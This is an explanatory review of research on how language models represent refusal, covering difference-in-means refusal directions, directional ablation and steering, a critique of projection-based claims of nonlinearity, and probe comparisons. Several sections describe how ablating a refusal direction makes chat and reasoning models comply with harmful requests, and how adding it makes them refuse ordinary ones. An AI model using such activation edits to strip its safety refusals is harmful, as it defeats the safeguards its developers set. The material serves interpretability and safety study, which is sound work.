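# Nonlinear structure in how language models represent refusal, and steering by rotation

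## How refusal is read and changed inside a language model

Refusal is when a language model declines a request. A chat model asked how to make a weapon will usually apologise and offer something else, because its developers trained it to do so after it had learned to produce text. This behaviour corresponds to a measurable signal in the numbers the model computes as it produces its answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that changing those numbers along one direction was enough to switch refusal off and on in 13 chat models. Researchers have since disputed how much of refusal that direction captures. Part of the dispute is whether the signal is linear, as a single direction suggests, or has a curved structure that a single direction misses.

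### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector of (typically) a few thousand numbers, and it updates that vector in a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Every layer has two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

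$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so whatever one block writes along a direction stays there for later blocks to read, unless another block cancels it.

The equations leave out a normalisation step. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that appear in most refusal studies rescale the vector before each block reads it, using a method that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for an older one. For a vector $a$ with $n$ entries and a learned gain $g$, RMSNorm computes

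$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(a)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(a) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_{i} a_i^2}.$$

Multiplying $a$ by ten leaves the result unchanged. Before the gain is applied, every output lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{n}$. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the gain stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid centred at the origin. A block therefore receives an activation's direction but not its length, which is one reason to steer by rotation. Length still matters in the residual stream, because adding a block's output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

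Most studies read refusal at the last token of the prompt. Chat templates surround the user's message with marker tokens, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the final marker. A model that answers immediately therefore has to select an opening such as "I'm sorry" or "Sure" at that position. This conventional position is not always the best choice. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in three models and found that the best layer and template position were different in each.

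### Finding a direction and moving along it

The usual way to find a refusal direction is difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at a chosen layer and position, and subtract:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t), \qquad r = \mu - \nu.$$

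The vector $r$ has a length, the distance between the two averages, and a direction, which the unit vector $\hat{r} = r/\lVert r\rVert$ isolates. Additive steering moves an activation by a multiple of $r$, and directional ablation deletes its component along $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x + \alpha r \quad \text{(additive steering)}, \qquad x' = x - (\hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{r} \quad \text{(directional ablation)}.$$

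A positive $\alpha$ moves the activation towards the harmful average, and a negative $\alpha$ moves it away. Ablation sets every activation's coordinate along $\hat{r}$ to zero.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and harmful prompts average $(5, 1)$ while harmless ones average $(2, 1)$, so that $r = (3, 0)$. An activation at $(4, 3)$ moves to $(7, 3)$ under additive steering with $\alpha = 1$, and to $(0, 3)$ under ablation. Harmless prompts average 2 on that axis, so ablation moves the activation well past them. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that ablation assumes without justification that zero means "no refusal". Their correction adds back the harmless average's component along $r$, which would leave the example at $(2, 3)$. On one recurrent model, plain ablation produced gibberish, while the corrected version produced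 coherent text. "Affine" here means linear with a shifted zero point, not curved.

### The single-direction claim and its limits

Arditi and colleagues worked with five families of open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, they computed a candidate $r$ for each layer and each template position after the instruction. They then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the candidate that best removed refusal when ablated and best caused it when added, with little other change in behaviour. They tested it on 100 new harmful instructions and 100 new harmless ones. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions, but ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token cut refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse ordinary requests. For example, one model declined to list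 the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The side effects were small. With the ablation built into the weights, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 1.4 points for the largest model in each of the five families. Scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 22.6% with its default one. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen 7B. So at least in the Llama-2 family, something besides the erased component can keep the model from complying.

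This is strong causal evidence that an effective direction for controlling refusal exists, but weak evidence about the shape of the refusal representation. A push along a straight line can move activations across a curved boundary as easily as across a flat one, and the experiments did not measure how the activations were arranged. Arditi and colleagues describe the work as an existence proof and leave open what the direction means, which could be "harm" or "danger".

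Later work has mostly found more refusal directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that can each control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed one direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them raised refusal in much the same way. Ablation did show a difference between them, since the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories after the safety direction was removed.

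Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal. In two models, one direction controlled refusals of harmful requests nearly as well as five. For refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything, even five fell short. In the smaller model, removing three or more directions damaged the coherence of the answers, so the shortfall there may partly reflect the method. None of these results shows curvature, because a flat five-dimensional subspace is still linear.

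Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, fit the original claim less well. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) repeated the ablation on four of them. On 487 held-out prompts, refusal rates fell from 30–93%, depending on the model, to about 10% or less. Results were less consistent on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, where mean compliance scores after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The ablation also clearly hurt reasoning performance, with scores on hard benchmarks typically dropping by 5–30% in relative terms. These losses are not directly comparable with those Arditi and colleagues reported for chat models, because the earlier benchmarks were less demanding.

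A refusal direction could look unreliable even if the geometry were flat. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered one reasoning model against refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. The model complied with 39% when they kept its original chain of thought, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote a new one under steering. Given the new chain of thought without steering, it complied with 48%. Part of the refusal signal therefore passes through the written reasoning, where a change to the activations at the end of the prompt cannot reach it.

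### Harmful prompts and refused prompts

Difference in means, as defined above, compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, although the name "refusal direction" suggests a comparison of refused prompts with answered ones. In a well-behaved model the two comparisons are nearly the same, so the distinction is easy to miss.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, these prompts clustered by harmfulness, so an answered harmful prompt lay near other harmful prompts. At the last token of the whole prompt, they clustered by whether the model refused, so the same prompt lay near other answered prompts. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions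 was only about 0.1.

They also tested causation by adding a question to each instruction that asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the added question, steering along either direction could make the model refuse harmless requests.

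One weakness of the clustering evidence is that two prompts may land apart at the last instruction token simply because they end in different tokens. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at that position in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the identity of the token explained the projections. The question-and-answer test is harder to explain this way, so the argument relies more on it.

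Translated prompts provide more evidence for the separation. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 18 languages. In languages such as Hindi and Swahili, a linear classifier reading the activations still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one at least 85% of the time, yet the models often complied with the harmful prompts. They propose that the model refuses only if $\hat{r}^{\top}x > \tau$, and that these prompts carry a readable harm signal that projects too weakly onto $\hat{r}$ to exceed $\tau$.

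Most studies of refusal geometry label prompts without considering how the model responded. Yamaguchi and colleagues and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead sorted prompts by the models' responses. When the labels describe only the prompts, a curved pattern may reflect harmfulness, or the topics and phrasing of the two datasets, more than the decision to refuse.

### Four things "nonlinear" can mean

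The claim that refusal is nonlinear can mean at least four things. Any one of them can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

One form of nonlinearity is a curved boundary between the classes. If harmless prompts formed a disc and harmful prompts formed a ring around it, no straight line would separate them. Difference in means would fail completely, because the ring and the disc would have the same centre. Evidence for a curved boundary would be a classifier with a curved boundary outperforming one with a flat boundary on prompts that were not used to train either.

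A different claim is that each class lies on a curved surface. This can be true even when linear reading and linear steering both work perfectly. For example, if the classes form two identical arches, one raised entirely above the other, a horizontal line separates them, and adding the difference in means moves the lower arch exactly onto the upper one. Evidence for this claim therefore has to come from distances or curvature measured within a class. RMSNorm complicates these measurements because normalised activations lie on an ellipsoid whatever the prompt is about, so cooking questions would show some curvature too. Such measurements are evidence about refusal only if they differ from those for unrelated prompts.

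The direction may also change from layer to layer, even if the boundary within each layer is flat. The signal's path through the network would then bend, which can be detected by comparing directions between layers. Arditi and colleagues took a direction from one layer and successfully ablated it at every layer, but this result doesn't rule out such a change. Removing a signal early can keep it from reaching later layers, even if they would have carried it along another direction.

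Finally, behaviour may not change in proportion to movement along the direction. Joad and colleagues saw refusal rise with steering strength and then level off, and Ifebi and colleagues found that models usually either refused or complied across a whole language. A flat mechanism can produce both patterns. Suppose the probability of refusal is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the position along the direction. Moving from $z=-4$ to $z=-2$ raises it from 2% to 12%, and the next step of the same size raises it to 50%. So levelling off is not evidence that the activations are curved. A stronger test would take activations that start at the same position along the direction and move them the same distance along it. If refusal depended only on that position, they would all respond alike.

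## Two-dimensional projections of harmful and harmless prompts

Activations have too many coordinates to plot, so researchers often reduce each activation to two coordinates and draw a scatter plot with harmful and harmless prompts in different colours. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, did this for six small models and concluded that refusal is inherently nonlinear. Their main evidence is that two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, separated harmful from harmless prompts more cleanly than PCA, which is linear. If the inference holds, it suggests a curved boundary between the classes. Whether it holds depends on what each method preserves of the original activations and on how the separation was scored.

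### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. It subtracts the average activation $\bar{x}$ from each of the $N$ activations and computes the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}.$$

The eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue, $v_1$, is the direction of greatest variance. The eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, $v_2$, is the direction of greatest variance among those orthogonal to $v_1$. An activation $x$ is plotted at $\big(v_1^{\top}(x-\bar{x}),\, v_2^{\top}(x-\bar{x})\big)$. No linear projection onto two dimensions keeps more of the variance.

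PCA does not use labels. If harmful and harmless prompts differ along a direction with little variance, they can overlap in the plot even though a hyperplane separates them perfectly. The first two components may also capture very little of the variance. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) applied PCA to 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had turned into 768-dimensional vectors, and the first two components captured less than 7% of the variance.

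t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) works differently. It has no fixed rule for turning an activation into a position, and instead moves points around the plot until near neighbours in the data are near neighbours on the page. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps. For each point $i$, the algorithm turns distances into probabilities that another point $j$ is its neighbour:

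$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_k-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}, \qquad P_{ij}=\frac{P_{i|j}+P_{j|i}}{2N}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The algorithm sets it so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses through a setting called perplexity. In the plot, where point $i$ sits at $y_i$, a different curve gives the corresponding probabilities:

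$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

The algorithm then moves the points step by step to reduce $\sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log(P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$. This sum grows quickly when close neighbours in the data (large $P$) end up far apart in the plot (small $Q$). Pairs that are far apart in the data have a $P$ near zero, so their distance in the plot matters much less. t-SNE therefore preserves neighbourhoods but not the distances between clusters.

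UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) also works from neighbours. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start by finding the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point. A link from point $i$ to its neighbour $j$ gets the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\max(0,\, d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. That neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. The algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights from each point add up to $\log_2 k$, and merges the two directions of each link into $w_{ij}+w_{ji}-w_{ij}w_{ji}$. It then lays out the network in the plane. Linked points pull each other together, while each point pushes away a random sample of the others.

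### Scoring the separation

Hildebrandt and colleagues scored each projection with the generalized discrimination value (GDV), which Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, had introduced to compare layers of a neural network. The calculation first standardises every coordinate $d$ separately and halves it:

$$s_{n,d} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{x_{n,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d},$$

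where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate over all the points. Let $\bar{d}(C_l)$ be the average distance between two points of class $l$, and $\bar{d}(C_l,C_m)$ the average distance between a point of class $l$ and a point of class $m$. With $K$ classes in $D$ dimensions,

$$\mathrm{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l}\bar{d}(C_l) \;-\; \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{l<m}\bar{d}(C_l,C_m)\right].$$

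For two classes, the score is the average within-class distance minus the between-class distance, divided by $\sqrt{D}$. Full overlap gives 0, and very strong separation gives about −1. Schilling and colleagues tested it on pairs of round Gaussian clusters centred at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Clusters with a standard deviation of 0.2 scored −0.72, and those with a standard deviation of 1, which overlap heavily, scored −0.14.

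### The six models

The six models were two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families, and the largest had 3.2 billion parameters. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from AdvBench, a set of requests for testing attacks on safety-trained models. Hildebrandt and colleagues ran equal numbers of each through a chat-style template and stored the residual stream at the last token after every attention and MLP block. They then applied all three methods. The table gives the lowest GDV each method reached in each model, with the layer and block where it occurred.

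| Model (layers) | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (16) | −0.45 (12, attention) | −0.62 (9, MLP) | −0.69 (16, MLP) |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | −0.51 (24, attention) | −0.60 (11, MLP) | −0.80 (15, attention) |
| Qwen2-0.5B (24) | −0.46 (1, attention) | −0.73 (5, attention) | −0.87 (5, MLP) |
| Qwen2-1.5B (28) | −0.44 (4, attention) | −0.71 (2, MLP) | −0.89 (18, attention) |
| Bloom-560M (24) | −0.41 (5, MLP) | −0.60 (23, attention) | −0.65 (22, MLP) |
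| Bloom-3B (30) | −0.40 (6, MLP) | −0.63 (28, attention) | −0.66 (25, MLP) |

These scores describe the reduced coordinates, not the full activations. Hildebrandt and colleagues don't state how many dimensions they kept, but their plots have two, so the calculations below assume two unless otherwise noted.

In the PCA column, harmful and harmless prompts separate at some layer in all six models. Because PCA uses no labels, the difference between the two classes must be among the largest sources of variation in the activations at those layers. This fits the finding of Arditi and colleagues that a single direction strongly affects refusal, and extends the evidence to Bloom, a model family they didn't test.

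Hildebrandt and colleagues take the other two columns as evidence for a stronger claim, that refusal is both multidimensional and nonlinear. In every model, UMAP separated harmful from harmless prompts better than t-SNE did, and t-SNE did better than PCA. At layer 18 of Qwen2-1.5B, UMAP showed two compact clusters with a wide gap between them. At layer 11 of the same model, the harmful prompts split into sub-clusters, which might correspond to finer features of harmfulness.

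The sub-clusters are at most evidence that refusal is multidimensional, not that it is nonlinear. In the Wikipedia data, UMAP and t-SNE both grouped paragraphs by topic, such as video games or mathematics, and harmful prompts also have topics. Such clusters can sit at different points in a flat space. Joad and colleagues computed separate refusal directions that produced different styles of refusal, and each direction was a straight line.

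### What a perfectly flat boundary would score

A PCA score of −0.45 is only weak evidence against linearity, as a simple example shows. Suppose a plot has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On the horizontal axis, every harmless prompt sits at −1 and every harmful prompt at +1. The vertical axis is Gaussian noise with the same distribution for both classes. A vertical line separates the classes perfectly.

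Standardising and halving puts the classes at −0.5 and 0.5 and gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.5. Two prompts of the same class differ only in their noise, by an average of $1/\sqrt{\pi}\approx 0.564$. Two prompts of different classes are also 1 apart horizontally, so if $\delta$ is the difference in their noise, their average distance is $\mathbb{E}\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\approx 1.200$. The score is

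$$\mathrm{GDV} = \frac{0.564-1.200}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.45.$$

PCA's best scores in the six models ranged from −0.40 to −0.51. Two classes that a straight line separates perfectly can score in the middle of that range if the data also vary along one unrelated axis. The Llama-3.2-3B score of −0.51 can be explained the same way. Hildebrandt and colleagues describe compact harmful clusters and widely spread harmless prompts in that model. If all the vertical noise in the example belongs to the harmless class, the score becomes about −0.57, although the boundary is still straight.

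The score also changes with irrelevant variation. The same two classes score −1 without the noise axis and −0.28 with a second one. Schilling and colleagues designed the GDV to be comparable across layers of different widths and showed that copying a coordinate leaves it unchanged, but adding a coordinate of independent noise does change it. A ring of harmful prompts around a single central point of harmless ones, which no straight line can separate, scores about −0.26, close to the previous score. So the GDV can't distinguish a flat boundary from a curved one. It measures the gap between classes relative to all the other variation in the plot.

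### Why t-SNE and UMAP score better anyway

The scoring also puts PCA at a disadvantage, because PCA's coordinates are uncorrelated and the GDV standardises each one separately. Let $g$ be the distance between the two class averages after standardising. With two equal classes and two uncorrelated axes, $g$ can't exceed 1, and the mean squared distance between points in different classes is $1+g^2/2$. The average distance between such points is therefore at most $\sqrt{1.5}\approx 1.22$, and the GDV can't fall below −0.87 however well the classes separate. PCA could not have reached UMAP's score of −0.89 in Qwen2-1.5B.

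t-SNE and UMAP are free of this limit because their coordinates can be correlated. As de Bodt and colleagues point out, the axes of such plots have no meaning of their own, and turning the whole picture changes nothing about how well it fits the data. It can change the GDV a great deal. The pair of clusters that scored −0.72 for Schilling and colleagues lies on a diagonal, so both axes register the gap. If the picture is turned until the gap lies along one axis, the score weakens to about −0.40, although no distance between any two points has changed.

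Clusters that are diffuse in the activations can also look tight in a t-SNE plot. Adding the same constant $c$ to every squared distance multiplies each term in the formula for $P_{j|i}$ by $\exp(-c/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the plot doesn't change. Independent noise in many dimensions has close to the same effect, because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance.

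Bergam and colleagues based a proof on this property. They measured cluster strength with the silhouette score, which compares a point's distances to its own cluster with its distances to the nearest other cluster and has a maximum of 1. For two clusters of equal size, they constructed data sets with every silhouette score between 0 and 1 that all share the same t-SNE plot, in which the clusters score 1. They also constructed a data set to match the t-SNE plot of a real data set of 2,638 cells. The two plots were nearly indistinguishable, but the clusters in the constructed data were much weaker. Both data sets had the same order of near and far neighbours, so a plot with clearly separated classes is still evidence that prompts mostly have neighbours of their own class. But the plot can't show how strongly the classes separate, which Hildebrandt and colleagues measured with the GDV.

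t-SNE also produces clean clusters when the true boundary is flat. Bergam and colleagues ran it on points from two high-dimensional Gaussian clouds, and the two clusters came out clearly. If two such clouds have the same size and shape, no curved boundary separates them better than a flat one. The optimisation itself adds to the effect. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) describes a proof by Linderman and Steinerberger that the algorithm's opening phase, which strengthens the attraction between neighbours, makes each cluster shrink.

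UMAP pulls neighbours together even more strongly than t-SNE. According to de Bodt and colleagues, who include UMAP's lead author, this makes its clusters more compact and pronounced. One would expect the ranking in the table from the algorithms alone. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four* (2025) likewise reports that t-SNE and UMAP are the most suitable methods for identifying clusters and that PCA is unsuitable. Tight clustering can hide intermediate cases. de Bodt and colleagues note that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one ancestry cluster in a t-SNE or UMAP plot of genetic data, even though the child's genome lies between two. A borderline prompt could similarly appear inside the harmful or the harmless cluster.

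### Picking the best layer, and the missing control

With two blocks per layer, each model has between 32 and 60 places to measure, and the table keeps only the best (lowest) score for each method. This favours t-SNE and UMAP, which can give different plots on different runs, so their best score is partly luck. PCA gives the same answer every time. Hildebrandt and colleagues report one score for each model and method, with no range over repeated runs. Repeating the runs wouldn't remove every problem, though. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that on some data sets the projections change from run to run, while on others they are extremely stable but fit noise.

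McInnes and colleagues warned that UMAP can find structure in noise, and they urged particular care with fewer than 500 samples because its approximations can then give poor layouts. Hildebrandt and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used, so it's unclear whether the warning about small samples applies.

The study has no linear null model, which would deal with most of these objections. One could draw artificial activations from two Gaussian clouds with the measured class averages and shared covariance, so that the best boundary between the clouds is flat by construction. One could then run UMAP on these activations, search the same layers for the best score, and see whether it also reaches about −0.8. If it does, the gap between UMAP and PCA is no evidence of curvature. If the real activations score much better than the artificial ones, something beyond the averages and covariance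 is responsible, though it could still be sub-clusters rather than a curved boundary.

The comparison also lacks a fair linear baseline. Hildebrandt and colleagues computed the difference in means at every layer, which uses the labels as PCA does not, but they don't report how well the prompts separate along it. They also don't report a GDV for the full activations, although Schilling and colleagues proposed the score as a measure that needs no projection, partly because t-SNE plots depend so heavily on their settings. Schilling and Patrick Krauss co-wrote both papers. De Bodt and colleagues advise against any further calculation on two-dimensional plots, since it picks up the distortions along with the data. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes on held-out prompts avoids the plots.

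### How separation changes with depth

Hildebrandt and colleagues also tracked the separation across layers and found a different profile in each model family. These profiles are based mainly on PCA.

In the Qwen2 models, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts appears early and is strongest at the first layer of the 0.5B model and the fourth layer of the 1.5B model. The early layers spread the difference over several principal components, and later layers concentrate it in the first component. The distance between the two classes then stays stable while the harmful prompts move closer together.

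In the Bloom models, harmful and harmless prompts already differ along the first principal component at the initial layer. Separation peaks at the fifth layer of the smaller model and the sixth layer of the larger one, then weakens as each class spreads out and the two move closer together. The UMAP projections also show sub-clusters, but among the harmless prompts. Hildebrandt and colleagues say that Bloom tends to misclassify harmless instructions as harmful, but they don't report responses or error rates to support this.

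In the Llama models, harmful and harmless prompts start out mixed together and separate gradually across the layers. The best PCA scores come at layer 12 of 16 in the 1B model and layer 24 of 28 in the 3B, and the classes stay more mixed in the 1B. Hildebrandt and colleagues connect this with the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so a narrower model has to overlap them more.

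t-SNE and UMAP don't reproduce these profiles. In both Bloom models, they scored best in the last fifth or so of the network, where PCA shows the separation fading. In Llama-3.2-3B they scored best around the middle, well before PCA's peak. In Qwen2-1.5B, t-SNE scored best at layer 2 and UMAP at layer 18. The methods probably differ because PCA shows only the largest sources of variation. If some other difference between prompts grows with depth, it can displace harmfulness from the leading components, and the classes will seem to merge even if the gap between them is intact along another direction. This may explain the decline in the Bloom models.

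It's also hard to attribute the profiles to architecture, as Hildebrandt and colleagues do. Each family has only two models, and the families differ in their training data and in how their developers aligned them.

The early peak in separation in Qwen2-0.5B probably reflects the words in the prompts more than any decision about refusal. After the first attention block, the last token has received information from the rest of the prompt only once, and that information is close to a weighted mixture of the individual tokens. AdvBench and Alpaca differ a great deal in vocabulary, so even a model that never refused anything could show two clusters.

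The labels describe only the prompts, and the study reports no refusal rates, so it is unclear whether the clusters reflect harmfulness or refusal. Plotting harmful prompts that the models answered, as Zhao and colleagues did, would help to distinguish the two.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with responses as labels or with a linear control, though researchers still cite it, for example in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026). The closest thing to a follow-up comes from Wollschläger and colleagues at the Technische Universität München, who studied refusal by changing the activations instead of plotting them. They found that two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, because changing the activation along one can alter the effect of the other. They identified refusal directions that stay independent when both linear and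 nonlinear effects are counted. This nonlinearity lies in how later layers process a change, and it can occur even when a flat boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts at every layer.

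## Linear and nonlinear classifiers trained on activations

Researchers can test for a curved boundary without a plot by comparing linear and nonlinear classifiers on the full activations. In studies so far, classifiers with curved boundaries have had at most a small and inconsistent advantage, and much of the remaining error seems to come from the choice of training prompts.

### Linear, MLP and kernel probes

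A probe turns an activation $x$ into a score $s(x)$ and predicts "harmful" when the score is positive, or "refused" if the labels record refusals. Its boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results:

$$s(x) = w^{\top}x + b.$$

The boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Logistic regression, the most common choice, fits $w$ and $b$ so that $1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$ best estimates the probability of the label. Difference in means also gives a linear probe, with $w=r$ and $b$ setting the threshold.

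An MLP probe puts a small neural network between the activation and the score:

$$s(x) = v^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + c) + b,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W$ defines a hyperplane, and the boundary can bend wherever it crosses one. The result is a surface of flat pieces that can approximate a smooth curve if $W$ has enough rows.

A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. In its basic form, that boundary is also a hyperplane. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the SVM instead scores a new activation by its closeness to the training examples $x_i$:

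$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i \exp\!\big(-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2\big) + b.$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ for a harmful example and $-1$ for a harmless one. The weights $\alpha_i$ are zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary and well away from it, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. When a prompt's activation is far from all the training examples, every term in the sum is close to zero and only $b$ remains, so the classifier gives all such prompts the same answer. The distances also depend on the lengths of the activations, so a difference in length alone can help an RBF classifier separate harmful from harmless examples.

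Four points are enough to defeat a linear probe. Put harmful prompts at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and harmless ones at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Under any linear probe, the scores of the two harmful prompts add up to $2b$, and so do the scores of the two harmless prompts. But the harmful prompts need a positive sum and the harmless ones a negative sum, so no linear probe can classify all four correctly. An MLP probe with two hidden units can, using the score

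$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)-1 = |x_1+x_2|-1,$$

which is $1$ for both harmful prompts and $-1$ for both harmless ones. An RBF classifier with equal weights and $b=0$ also works. It gives harmful prompts a score of $(1-e^{-4\gamma})^2$ and harmless prompts the negative of that, for any $\gamma>0$.

A linear probe can detect some interactions between features. Suppose a request is harmful only if it combines a violent verb with a human target, so that killing a person counts but killing a computer process does not. If each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the linear rule $x_1+x_2>1.5$ picks out the harmful requests. Even the four-point pattern becomes linearly separable if the model computes the product $x_1x_2$ and stores it in a third coordinate. A language model has thousands of coordinates and many layers in which to do this, so a linear probe can sometimes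 detect a complicated concept.

### Why training accuracy proves nothing

Suppose a researcher has 832 labelled prompts and a model whose activations have 3,584 coordinates, as those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B do. Append a 1 to each activation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $X$. Collect the labels, each $+1$ or $-1$, in a vector $y$. A linear probe classifies every training prompt correctly if it solves

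$$X\begin{pmatrix} w\\ b\end{pmatrix} = y.$$

This is a system of 832 equations in 3,585 unknowns. It has a solution for every possible $y$ if no row of $X$ is a linear combination of the others, which small differences between prompts are normally enough to ensure. A hyperplane can then separate the prompts under their true labels or under random ones.

A hyperplane can reproduce every possible labelling of up to 3,585 prompts in general position. With twice as many prompts (7,170), it can still reproduce exactly half of the possible labellings.

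Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that refusal is linear or nonlinear, because both kinds of probe can achieve it. Only held-out prompts can distinguish the two, and even that comparison is harder to interpret when the training set is small. Many boundaries may then fit the training data perfectly, and training details, such as how strongly the method penalises large weights, determine which one a probe learns. A nonlinear probe may beat a linear one on new prompts because its penalty happened to suit the data, even if the true boundary is flat.

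### What a fair comparison needs

Linear and nonlinear probes should be trained on the same activations from the same prompts and tuned equally. The held-out prompts should come from a different source than the training prompts, because accuracy on a random split of one collection can be much higher than accuracy on new sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained SVMs on last-layer activations from seven models, using harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two collections. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same sources, but fell to between 0% and 43% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two other sets of harmful requests.

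Those two test sets contain only harmful requests, so an accuracy near zero means the probe classified almost everything as harmless. A badly placed threshold could cause this even if the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

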